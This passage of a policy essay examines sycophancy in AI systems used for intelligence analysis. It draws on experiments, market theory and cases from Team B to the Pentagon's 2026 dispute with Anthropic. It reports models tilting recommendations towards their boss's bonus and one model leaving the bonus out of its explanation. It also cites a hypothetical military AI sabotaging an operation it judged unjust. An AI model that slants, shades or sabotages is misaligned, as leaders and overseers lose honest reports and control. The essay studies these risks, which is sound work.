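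A gap this small could be chance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065). When So and Imas compared the chief executive with the board and the auditor combined, the gap was 4.2 points (p = 0.027). If they had counted gaps in either direction, as researchers more often do, the p-values would have been 0.129 and 0.055, and neither would have met the usual 5% standard.

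Other results make chance a less likely explanation. The study by So and Imas included a placebo decision about a $75,000 machine, which would not affect operating income because of how companies account for equipment. The bonus had no detectable effect on this decision, whoever the model reported to. The models were therefore not simply more cautious whenever the company was near its target.

In a follow-up with four of the models, the system always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The models increased their cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to their own boss and by 4.2 points when it went to the other executive. All four models showed a larger increase for their own boss. In the main experiment, some models recommended spending $45,000 on research, which would save exactly the $30,000 the chief executive needed. When the forecast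 was below the target, this happened in 30 of 320 trials in which the models reported to him and 13 of 320 in which they reported to the auditor. It never happened when the forecast already met the target.

Personal loyalty may not be the whole explanation. In another version, nobody received a bonus, and the target was the earnings forecast the company had given its shareholders. The models increased their cuts by 13.6 points, about as much as for their boss's bonus. This comparison is less direct, according to So and Imas, because it changes the purpose of the target as well as who benefits. But the result suggests that the models may have treated their boss's bonus as a company goal.

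The models also differed widely. Five of the eight made significantly larger cuts, by 9.5 to 18.8 points, when they reported to the chief executive and his bonus was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no increase. But in the follow-up about three months later, o4-mini increased its cuts by 7.9 points when its boss's bonus was at stake. Most of the eight were small or older models, well behind the strongest of 2026. The eight were also chosen partly because So and Imas expected them to differ, so the average is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

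In a separate experiment, So and Imas told models how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research programme. Across six models, the gap between those reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor was 7.8 points. Nearly all of it arose because models reporting to the auditor cut less when the target was at risk. So and Imas excluded a seventh model, DeepSeek R1, after it moved sharply in the opposite direction. Including it reduced the gap to 4.2 points.

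The average effect is modest, and nobody has shown that it carries over to politics. But a government could easily make a similar change by moving the AI analyst from the intelligence agency to the prime minister's office and updating the line naming whom it serves. If its files include the speech in which he promised the strike, the analyst would have a boss and a document showing what he stands to gain, roughly as the models in the experiment did. A shift of a few points could decide a close case, though it would not matter if the evidence about the factory were clear.

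### Documents, standing instructions and further training

Officials can also choose which documents the system receives. If they send it the intercepted calls about the factory but not the customs records, "probably nerve agent" may be an honest reading of the documents it has.

Balani and Panda's results suggest that one awkward document can matter a lot. When the apparent effect had another cause and the summary included the check that revealed it, the model reached the right conclusion in all 120 responses, however the request was worded. It would have been very unlikely to do so if someone had left out the check. The order of the documents made no clear difference in So and Imas's study, though each trial used only two documents.

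Readers of a finished report may not know what went into it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarizes their investigation for CNN, an analyst had given a chatbot classified intercepts and details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write up the findings as an intelligence report. American aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the mistake.

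The case is evidence of error by the chatbot, since these accounts give no sign of sycophancy. But a report based on a slanted selection of documents could spread in the same way.

Standing instructions are text that the system's operators place before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The two sentences in So and Imas's experiment were standing instructions. Others set the length of reports, the priorities or how much doubt to mention. An official who tells the system to keep reports to three lines may only want to save the prime minister's time, but the system may then drop the words "moderate confidence". Some systems also keep a record of earlier conversations with each user. So and Imas cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that such context often increases sycophancy.

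Different offices may therefore get different answers from the same model without knowing why. According to The Indian Express, analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs AI use across the US military and intelligence agencies.

Further training changes the model itself. AI companies train their systems partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs. *PARROT* (2025) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy to this kind of training. An agency that retrained its AI analyst on the reports ministers had rated most useful could cause the same problem without anyone asking for flattery. An auditor can read a standing instruction, but would probably have to test a retrained model to find out whether it had become more agreeable.

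### Why agreement looks like confirmation

In the earlier calculation, the AI analyst was worth 20 to the prime minister, and all of that value came from reports that contradicted him. Suppose a slight slant turns one in ten of those reports, at random, into a confirmation. The analyst is then worth 18, the same as if the prime minister had ignored one contrary report in ten.

When the prime minister ignores a report, he knows that he has overruled his analyst, and an inquiry can later find the report. If the system has shifted towards his view, there may be no contrary report for him to overrule or for an inquiry to find. He will also be too confident, because he thinks the analyst is even-handed. If the slant turns half of the contrary reports into ones that agree with him, a report of nerve agent should raise his confidence from 60% to only 69%, but he will raise it to 86%. He may be unlikely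 to suspect a problem, since Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased.

The system's explanation may not show its user everything it considered. In one of So and Imas's trials, the model's written reasoning included the point that cancelling the research programme would win the chief executive his bonus, and that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. The explanation addressed to him recommended cancelling the programme because of the risk of delay and pressure on profits, and left out the bonus. So and Imas warn that this does not prove concealment, because a short explanation always leaves things out. Other explanations did mention the bonus.

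Balani and Panda cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which models endorsed both sides of a moral conflict in about half of cases when each side asked separately. Similarly, a defence minister and a foreign minister who disagree might each consult the AI analyst in private and arrive at cabinet believing it had backed them.

All of this evidence comes from business advice, statistics and personal dilemmas. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that language models meet the standards for American analysts, including independence from political considerations, but the notice contains no results. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether a leader's wishes or the reporting line shift an AI system's intelligence estimates, or to have repeated the earlier experiments on the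 strongest models of late 2026. Those models may be steadier if their makers have trained them to resist such cues, but Allen and Peterson's results are a reason not to assume so.

### Which countermeasures worked

Telling the models in general terms to be objective did not remove the effect that So and Imas found. Every model in the main experiment had such an instruction, and three other wordings of it did not work clearly better. The researchers then added one of four further statements to the instructions of models that reported to the chief executive. The table shows the results for the four models they could compare.

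| Addition to the instructions | Approximate increase in cuts when the bonus was at stake (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| An outside auditor will review the recommendation | 11.1 |
| Consider everyone with a stake in the company | 10.3 |
| First identify any conflicts of interest | 7.3 |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation | 1.9 |

Only the explicit warning about the bonus clearly worked, and it removed about four-fifths of the effect. The improvement from asking the model to identify conflicts itself could easily be chance. Changes in the models may also explain some of the differences, because So and Imas collected parts of the data about three months apart.

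When Balani and Panda pleaded with the model for complete honesty, it was no more accurate than when they made a neutral request. It misread the small study in four of 30 responses after the plea and in one of 30 after the neutral request, and it made no factual errors on the other summaries in either case. But they never combined the plea with pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether asking for honesty keeps a report accurate when the user is also pushing for an answer.

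Allen and Peterson suggest asking each question in a neutral, a confirming and a disconfirming form. If the answers differ, something other than the evidence is influencing them. To check the effect of the reporting line, So and Imas propose keeping the task the same and varying whether the boss stands to gain. An agency could run both checks on the factory question in an afternoon, though neither paper tested whether these checks improve the final decision. The prime minister's staff would also have to show him all the answers, because an aide who saw three versions could pass on only the most convenient one.

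The drawback of the warning that worked best is that someone has to know what the leader stands to gain and write it into the system's instructions. For the factory, they might write that the prime minister has promised the strike and that his promise must not affect the estimate. If the system runs in his own office, the people who would write that line work for him and can delete it at any time.

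## Whether users and markets favour agreeable systems

A company that sells a truthful AI analyst may lose business to one that sells an agreeable system. Suppose the prime minister tries two systems before buying one. The first says the factory probably makes pesticide, and the second says it makes nerve agent. If he buys the second because he prefers its answer, the first company has a reason to make its next system more agreeable. If enough customers choose this way, leaders won't need to rewrite a system's instructions, because every system on sale will already lean towards what its user wants to hear.

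Economists explained how this can happen long before chatbots existed, first for employees and then for newspapers.

### Why subordinates become yes-men

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) deals with employees whose work is hard to check. A manager who can't compare an employee's report with the truth compares it with his own opinion and rewards the employee when the two agree. The employee then has a reason to investigate, because the manager's opinion is usually close to the truth and careful work will bring the report closer to it too. But the employee also has a reason to find out what the manager thinks.

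Suppose an analyst starts with no idea what the factory makes, and his investigations give the right answer 80% of the time. His manager, who forms an opinion separately and is right 70% of the time, pays him a bonus whenever they agree. If the analyst doesn't know the manager's opinion, he does best by reporting what he found, which earns him the bonus 62% of the time. If he works harder and is right 95% of the time, he earns it 68% of the time. But if he overhears the manager say "nerve agent", he can repeat it and be certain of the bonus, so he has no reason to report honestly or even to investigate.

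In Prendergast's model, a larger bonus makes the employee work harder but also makes him conform more. The firm may therefore do better to reduce the bonus and accept less effort in return for more honesty.

This problem can also arise with an AI analyst, even though it doesn't need a bonus to keep working. If an agency retrains it on ministers' ratings, the ministers are in the position of Prendergast's manager, because for many intelligence questions nobody knows the answer when they give their ratings.

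### Why an honest source can look unreliable

Customers who want accurate information may still reward sources for agreeing with them, as Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers who don't know how good a newspaper is judge it partly by how plausible its reports seem, and reports that fit their beliefs seem more plausible. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards what their readers believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

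A leader can reasonably trust a system more when it agrees with him. Suppose the prime minister is 90% sure that the factory makes nerve agent, and he is trying out a new AI system. He thinks it equally likely that the system is good (right 95% of the time) or useless (right half the time). He should become 63% sure that it is good if it reports nerve agent, but only 22% sure if it reports pesticide. For a leader who starts out 60% sure that the factory makes nerve agent, the figures are 54% and 45%. So when an honest supplier's system contradicts leaders, the supplier loses the most credibility with the most confident ones, who may be the ones who most need to hear from it.

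Here the prime minister wants the most accurate system and takes agreement as a sign of accuracy. Calvert instead argues for consulting a like-minded adviser because that adviser's rare objections carry extra weight.

The problem shrinks if he later learns the truth. If inspectors prove that the factory makes pesticide, he should be 66% sure that a system is good if it reported pesticide, but only 9% sure if it reported nerve agent. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predicted less slant where customers get independent evidence of what happened. A weather forecaster's audience can see the next day whether the forecast was right. In intelligence, the truth may take years to emerge, and a strike on the factory could destroy the evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro also predicted that competition between separately owned sources could reduce slant.

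### What people preferred in experiments

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people preferred an AI that took their side. In their first experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel from an online forum and imagined themselves as the person describing it, whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

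In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeable responses about 9% higher and their likelihood of using the system again 13% higher. They also trusted it more, became more convinced that they had been right, and were less willing to make amends. Participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the agreeable chatbot as when describing the other one, so they don't seem to have noticed the slant.

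The second experiment is weaker evidence against truthful systems than it looks, because the comparison chatbot was not truthful either. It told people they were in the wrong whatever they had done, and they may have disliked the unfairness. The first experiment is a better test because outside readers had agreed that the person was at fault. The preference for agreement there was about as strong. But neither experiment included an AI that weighed both sides.

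Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to send a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after about three minutes with an ordinary one, or after a similar chat with one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

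The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. It also reduced errors on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot probably had these effects because an adviser who gives three reasons for your view and two against it may still mention something you had overlooked.

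With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing almost disappeared, but people did not move further apart than those who had decided alone. They rated this chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. Both differences are tiny, and the second could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o. But the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, which could be dangerous in a leader.

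In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses (8.4%). People who saw random examples dropped out more often (16%, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses). This may be a small sign that people avoid unwelcome evidence, although nobody asked them why they left.

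| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann | Batista and Griffiths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge one's own part in a quarrel | Make economic and social decisions | Find the rule behind three numbers |
| Main comparison | An AI that told users they were wrong | No AI | Random examples |
| Effect of the agreeable or ordinary AI | More conviction of being right | Choices moved away from first leanings | Fewer discoveries, more confidence |
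| Which AI people preferred | The agreeable one | The ordinary one, slightly, over a more sycophantic one | Not measured |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the number puzzle, people could learn only from the examples the chatbot chose, so when those were slanted, they had no other information. A chatbot that gives slanted tax advice can still explain the tax rules. Quarrels also involve people's opinions of themselves, unlike estimates of someone else's tax bill.

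The comparisons differ too. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with impartial evidence. An ordinary chatbot could easily be better than no advice but worse than impartial evidence. The comparison with impartial evidence matters more to a prime minister who already has analysts, because an agreeable system might displace something better.

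None of the experiments measured whether a truthful system would lose customers to an ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreement with stronger agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found that every one supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it, with no clear increase since 2024. They suggest that companies may already provide as much agreement as users like. If so, the market isn't pushing systems to become ever more flattering, but a strictly truthful system would still agree with its users less than they would like.

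Nobody tested leaders with political stakes either. The participants were paid volunteers from a research website, and they had no political use for the chatbot's answers. A prime minister can use an agreeable report to win over his cabinet, so he has a reason to want one even if he dislikes flattery. He also has much more to lose from being wrong than a volunteer who misses a $3 bonus. These pressures work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the experiments which is stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

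### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. People may therefore like individual flattering answers but object when they notice the pattern.

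That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users demanded the old model back, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

Customers may have wanted the model back for reasons other than flattery, such as its warmth, its style of writing or habits they had built around it. Agreement may, however, have been part of what they experienced as warmth. The version they got back was not the one that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and the people who complained in April may have been different from those who complained in August. Nobody assigned users to models at random, so the episode can't separate these explanations.

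Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o when they didn't know which they were using. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o gave more satisfying advice, but a three-minute chat could not reproduce an attachment formed over months. The complaints in April offer limited reassurance about intelligence analysis, because the flattery was easy to see. An update that moved estimates a few points towards what each user hoped might have drawn no complaints.

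### When competition serves the user

Competition can also make biased suppliers more honest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can do almost as well with several biased suppliers as with one that fully shares his aims, provided that the suppliers' biases roughly cancel out. The paper gives the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a different company's drugs. The advisers' aims average out to the doctor's own aim of choosing the best treatment.

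In the version of their model closest to government procurement, each company first fixes how its system will behave. The user then evaluates all the systems and signs a contract with the company whose system would serve him best. The companies care about what the user eventually does, whether or not he chose their system.

Suppose two companies could each build a system that always identifies what the factory makes. Like the prime minister, both count a wrong decision as a loss of 100. The first company also gains 150 from any strike, because its owners make missiles. The second loses 150 from any strike, because its owners trade with the country. The prime minister is 60% sure that the factory makes nerve agent, so he will bomb it unless he learns more. The average results are:

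| System the prime minister uses | Prime minister | Company that gains from strikes | Company that loses from strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, so he always bombs | −40 | 110 | −190 |
| Truthful | 0 | 90 | −90 |

The missile makers' company would rather sell the prime minister an uninformative system. But its rival is 100 better off if he uses a truthful one, so it offers one, and he chooses it. The average of the two companies' results always equals the prime minister's result, so any change that helps him must help at least one of them. That company therefore has a reason to offer him a better system whenever one is available.

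In general, the proof requires some weighted average of the suppliers' aims to match the user's, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. The user then loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned supplier. If both companies gained from strikes, one by 150 and the other by 50, no weighting could remove the bias towards strikes. The smallest possible error would be 25, so the proof would guarantee only that the prime minister loses no more than 50. That guarantee would be worthless, because he would lose only 40 with no analyst.

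Collina and colleagues, who call their analysis "highly stylized", also assume that the user can work out how each system behaves and draw the right conclusions from its reports. The leader in Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument can't do this. He can't tell which system is good, so he uses agreement with his own views as a clue.

There is some evidence that real models differ enough for their leanings to offset each other. Using American opinion surveys, Collina and colleagues found that the best weighted mixture of nine language models matched individual people's answers more closely than any single model did. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In a test with film ratings, the simple average of many versions of an AI reviewer did worse than the best single version. Opinions about films or public policy are also very different from a company's commercial interest in a war.

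The companies may also share a bias that does not cancel out. One may favour strikes and another oppose them, but both want the prime minister to renew their contracts. If both believe that agreeing with him will achieve this, adding a third company with the same belief won't help. The 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested came from competing companies, and all leaned towards the user.

A government with only one supplier lacks even the protection that suppliers with opposing biases would provide. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a user who wants to answer a series of yes-or-no questions correctly and knows how the system advising him behaves. The system's objective is for him to answer "yes" as often as possible. They proved that when the system uses the best strategy for that objective, he gets at most one and a half times as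 many answers right as he would without it. If the questions are unrelated, he gains nothing.

For example, suppose that 30 of 100 suspected sites are weapons plants, and the supplier wants the prime minister to treat as many sites as possible as dangerous. Its system flags all 30 weapons plants and 30 of the harmless sites. The prime minister knows this, so he gives each flagged site an even chance of being a weapons plant and decides to treat all 60 as dangerous. He is right about 70 sites, which are the 30 weapons plants and the 40 sites that the system cleared. He would also have been right about 70 if he had assumed that every site was harmless.

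### A user who wants agreement

In Collina and colleagues' result, competition protects the user's interests as the user sees them. Suppose the prime minister has promised a strike and, like the missile makers' company, would gain 150 from any strike. He will bomb the factory no matter what it makes. A truthful system is worth no more to him than an uninformative one, so competition gives the companies no reason to offer one.

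The model leaves out any value the leader places on the report itself, since his result depends only on what he does and what the factory makes. In practice, he may want a report supporting the strike that he can show his cabinet. Competition would then encourage companies to supply one. The people with the most to gain from a truthful report live near the factory and are not the companies' customers.

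The same market could therefore serve an undecided leader well but a committed one badly. If both use the same system, how it behaves depends partly on which leader the supplier is more worried about losing as a customer.

### Whether competition leaves any room for honesty

A more general form of this worry is that the character AI companies give their systems hardly matters, because customers will get what they want anyway. MacAskill and Davidson state this objection to their own view in *The importance of AI character* (2026). By character they mean stable dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that affect how a system behaves in ethically significant situations.

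Their objection has two parts. The first is that competition for profit, users and military power will limit which characters survive, perhaps favouring systems that never refuse military requests and that flatter their users. The second is that people will control how a system's character affects the outcome. A determined user can ignore the system's advice, change its instructions or retrain it, so small differences in character would matter little.

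MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures are strong but think they leave some room for choice, partly because AI companies with different cultures have all succeeded and their systems still differ noticeably. They add that a few companies, or even one, may lead the field at a crucial time and face little competition, and that users often don't know exactly what they want.

A government is an unusual customer because a single contract can be large enough for a supplier to change its product to keep it. But even a government has no preferred answer to most intelligence questions. If a minister asks how large a neighbour's wheat harvest will be, he probably wants the true figure, so the supplier is free to be honest. It has much less freedom when reporting on a factory that the prime minister has already promised to strike. The argument that suppliers can be honest is most convincing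 for important questions on which the leader is still undecided, because he is not yet looking for a particular answer and an honest report can change his decision.

They also argue that some changes bring large benefits at almost no cost to the supplier, because market pressure is weak in rare situations and users won't switch systems over a minor annoyance. For a government buyer, such changes might include showing how strong the evidence is, or adding a line about what would change the estimate, which is unlikely to make a minister cancel a contract.

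An honest conclusion about the factory could embarrass the prime minister and cost the supplier the contract. Such situations may be rare, but this buyer cares intensely about the answer when they arise. A truthful analyst still has an advantage over a system that refuses to help. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a military AI that sabotages an operation it considers unjust. The president then accuses its maker of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's obedient model. An analyst that reports "probably pesticide" and leaves the decision to the prime minister gives him less of an excuse to replace it.

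Another reply is that early choices can shape what people later expect and demand, an effect called path dependence. Users may be shocked by systems that lack ethical commitments if the first widely used ones have them, but may come to regard AI as an extension of their own will if the first ones simply obey. Early choices can also persist because companies reuse training data and use one generation of AI to help build the next.

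Government agencies could be especially prone to path dependence, because they write requirements and train staff around the systems they already have. Analysts who have spent five years with a system that flags uncertainty would probably notice if its replacement didn't. But the prime minister may never have used the old system, and an election can bring in a leader with no attachment to it. Path dependence could also entrench agreeable systems if agencies adopt those first, so it gives developers a reason to introduce honest ones early but doesn't itself favour them.

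MacAskill and Davidson add that governments will make demands of their own once AI becomes powerful enough to threaten them. They propose working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, and making it possible to verify that systems comply. This proposal suits a government analyst better than an ordinary commercial product, because the government buying the system can also make the rules. An opposition party that expects to win the next election has a reason to want the analyst to be honest, because it may soon depend on the same system. The prime minister has the same reason if he thinks he may lose, but he has to agree to the rules before he knows which of his plans they will obstruct.

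## How governments replace analysts and AI suppliers

A leader who dislikes what his analysts tell him can find other analysts. In two well-known cases before language models existed, American officials asked outsiders or political staff to reinterpret the intelligence agencies' evidence. Since 2025, American officials have dismissed senior intelligence officials, withdrawn finished reports and removed one AI company's products from the military. The dispute with that company was over what the military could do with the company's system, so the case is better evidence of how a government changes suppliers than of why a leader might want to.

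### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the American policy of easing tensions with Moscow, thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that a separate group write a competing estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. William Colby, the CIA's director, turned the idea down in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

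Bush approved three panels. Two dealt with the technical questions of Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members already took a harder view of Moscow than the CIA's analysts did.

The panel saw the same secret evidence as the analysts. It reported in December 1976 that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also criticized the CIA for focusing on weapons counts and assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

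That criticism had some merit, because an analyst who counts missiles can easily neglect what their owners want them for. But the panel also made serious errors. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

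Team B did not replace the CIA's analysts, who issued their own estimate that winter. It was gloomier than earlier ones, though new evidence may explain the change as well as the panel's influence does. Jimmy Carter became president a few weeks later and did not adopt Team B's view. But the panel's conclusions had already leaked to newspapers, and several of the people involved later worked for Ronald Reagan.

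A Senate subcommittee complained in 1978 that Team B's members had come from only one side of the debate. In 1989 a CIA review found that the regular estimates of 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore pushed the analysts further toward an error they were already making, and a panel that leaned the other way might have been more useful.

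### The Office of Special Plans, 2002

After the September 2001 attacks, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, had a few of his staff search existing intelligence for links between terrorist groups and governments. In 2002 his department also set up the Office of Special Plans to prepare policy on Iraq. Many accounts call both groups the Office of Special Plans. Neither was part of an intelligence agency, and both reported to officials who favoured war.

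In the summer of 2002, Feith's staff prepared a briefing that described Iraq and al-Qaeda as close partners. Part of the case was a reported meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer, which the agencies could not confirm. Feith's staff briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and CIA director George Tenet in August, and White House officials in September. The White House version included a slide criticizing how the agencies assessed such evidence, but Tenet's did not. The CIA therefore had no chance to answer the criticism before the White House heard it.

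The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was legal but inappropriate, because Feith's staff had given leaders an alternative intelligence assessment without clearly showing where it differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that policy officials are entitled to question intelligence. They are, and analysts whom no one questions will probably make more mistakes, but the White House also needed to hear the CIA's reply to the criticism.

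Feith's staff never took over the agencies' work, and analysts continued to doubt that Iraq and al-Qaeda were working together. But leaders who preferred the opposite conclusion now had a document supporting it. In January 2004 Vice President Dick Cheney was still recommending a magazine article based on a leaked memo from Feith as the best source on the subject. A few staff with access to the archive had given him an alternative to the CIA. An AI system that can search the same archive would make such a team even cheaper to set up.

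### The dismissals of 2025

A National Intelligence Council assessment made public in early May 2025 found that Venezuela's government had not directed Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. About a week later, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

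Critics thought Gabbard was the one politicizing intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that unless she produced evidence against the two officials, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Emails that reporters obtained later that month supported the critics' view. They showed that before the council finished its assessment, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked analysts to rewrite it so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. An official can reasonably ask analysts to add missing context, but Kent gave avoiding political harm as a reason for the changes.

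In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, news organizations had reported the agency's preliminary finding that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. President Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the sites. Officials said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

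The case that Hegseth punished Kruse for the finding rests mostly on timing, and Hegseth removed many senior officers that year, including two others on the same day. The administration also had a fair objection to the finding, which the agency itself had labelled preliminary and low-confidence. But whatever Hegseth's motive, other analysts saw a general lose his job after his agency contradicted the president, and they may write the next estimate more cautiously.

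### The CIA's retracted reports

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 of the agency's reports to be retracted or substantially revised. The CIA said the reports fell short of its analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed Team B under an earlier name, picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review under Deputy Director Michael Ellis reached the same conclusion.

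Ratcliffe released three of the reports with some passages blacked out. The 2015 report described pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. The 2020 report warned that contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development, and the 2021 report was about women's role in drawing people into violent white extremism. Lyngaas reported in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the agency had written the three under different administrations, including Trump's first.

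The critics mainly objected to who had made the judgment. Senator Mark R. Warner argued that intelligence professionals should decide whether analysis meets the standard, and that the board's members were political appointees (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile examined the report on women and extremism and thought its analysis was strong (*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, 2026).

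Outsiders can't settle the argument from three reports, because the other 16 are still secret. Even a sound report can be a poor use of the CIA's time, which seems a plausible complaint about the one on contraceptives. Both sides appealed to the rule that analysis should be independent of politics, but they disagreed about who was breaking it.

Retraction could matter more for an AI analyst than for a human who read the 2021 report and will remember it. A system that searches the agency's archive will probably not find the report once someone has removed it, so a leader who asks about extremism may get a different answer even though no one changed the system itself.

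### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human control.

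In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. The department was making the same demand of four leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

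On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and other heavy users six months. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The US military used Claude in that war too, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

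Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, was still sending Amodei contract language and told him that they were "very close". The Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March. Toropin (2026) called the move against the company unprecedented.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one of them while the case went on (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during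 a war.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other designation and the wider ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The majority saw the case as a disagreement over a contract term rather than punishment for speech, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

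The courts could reach opposite results partly because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Under the broader law, the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

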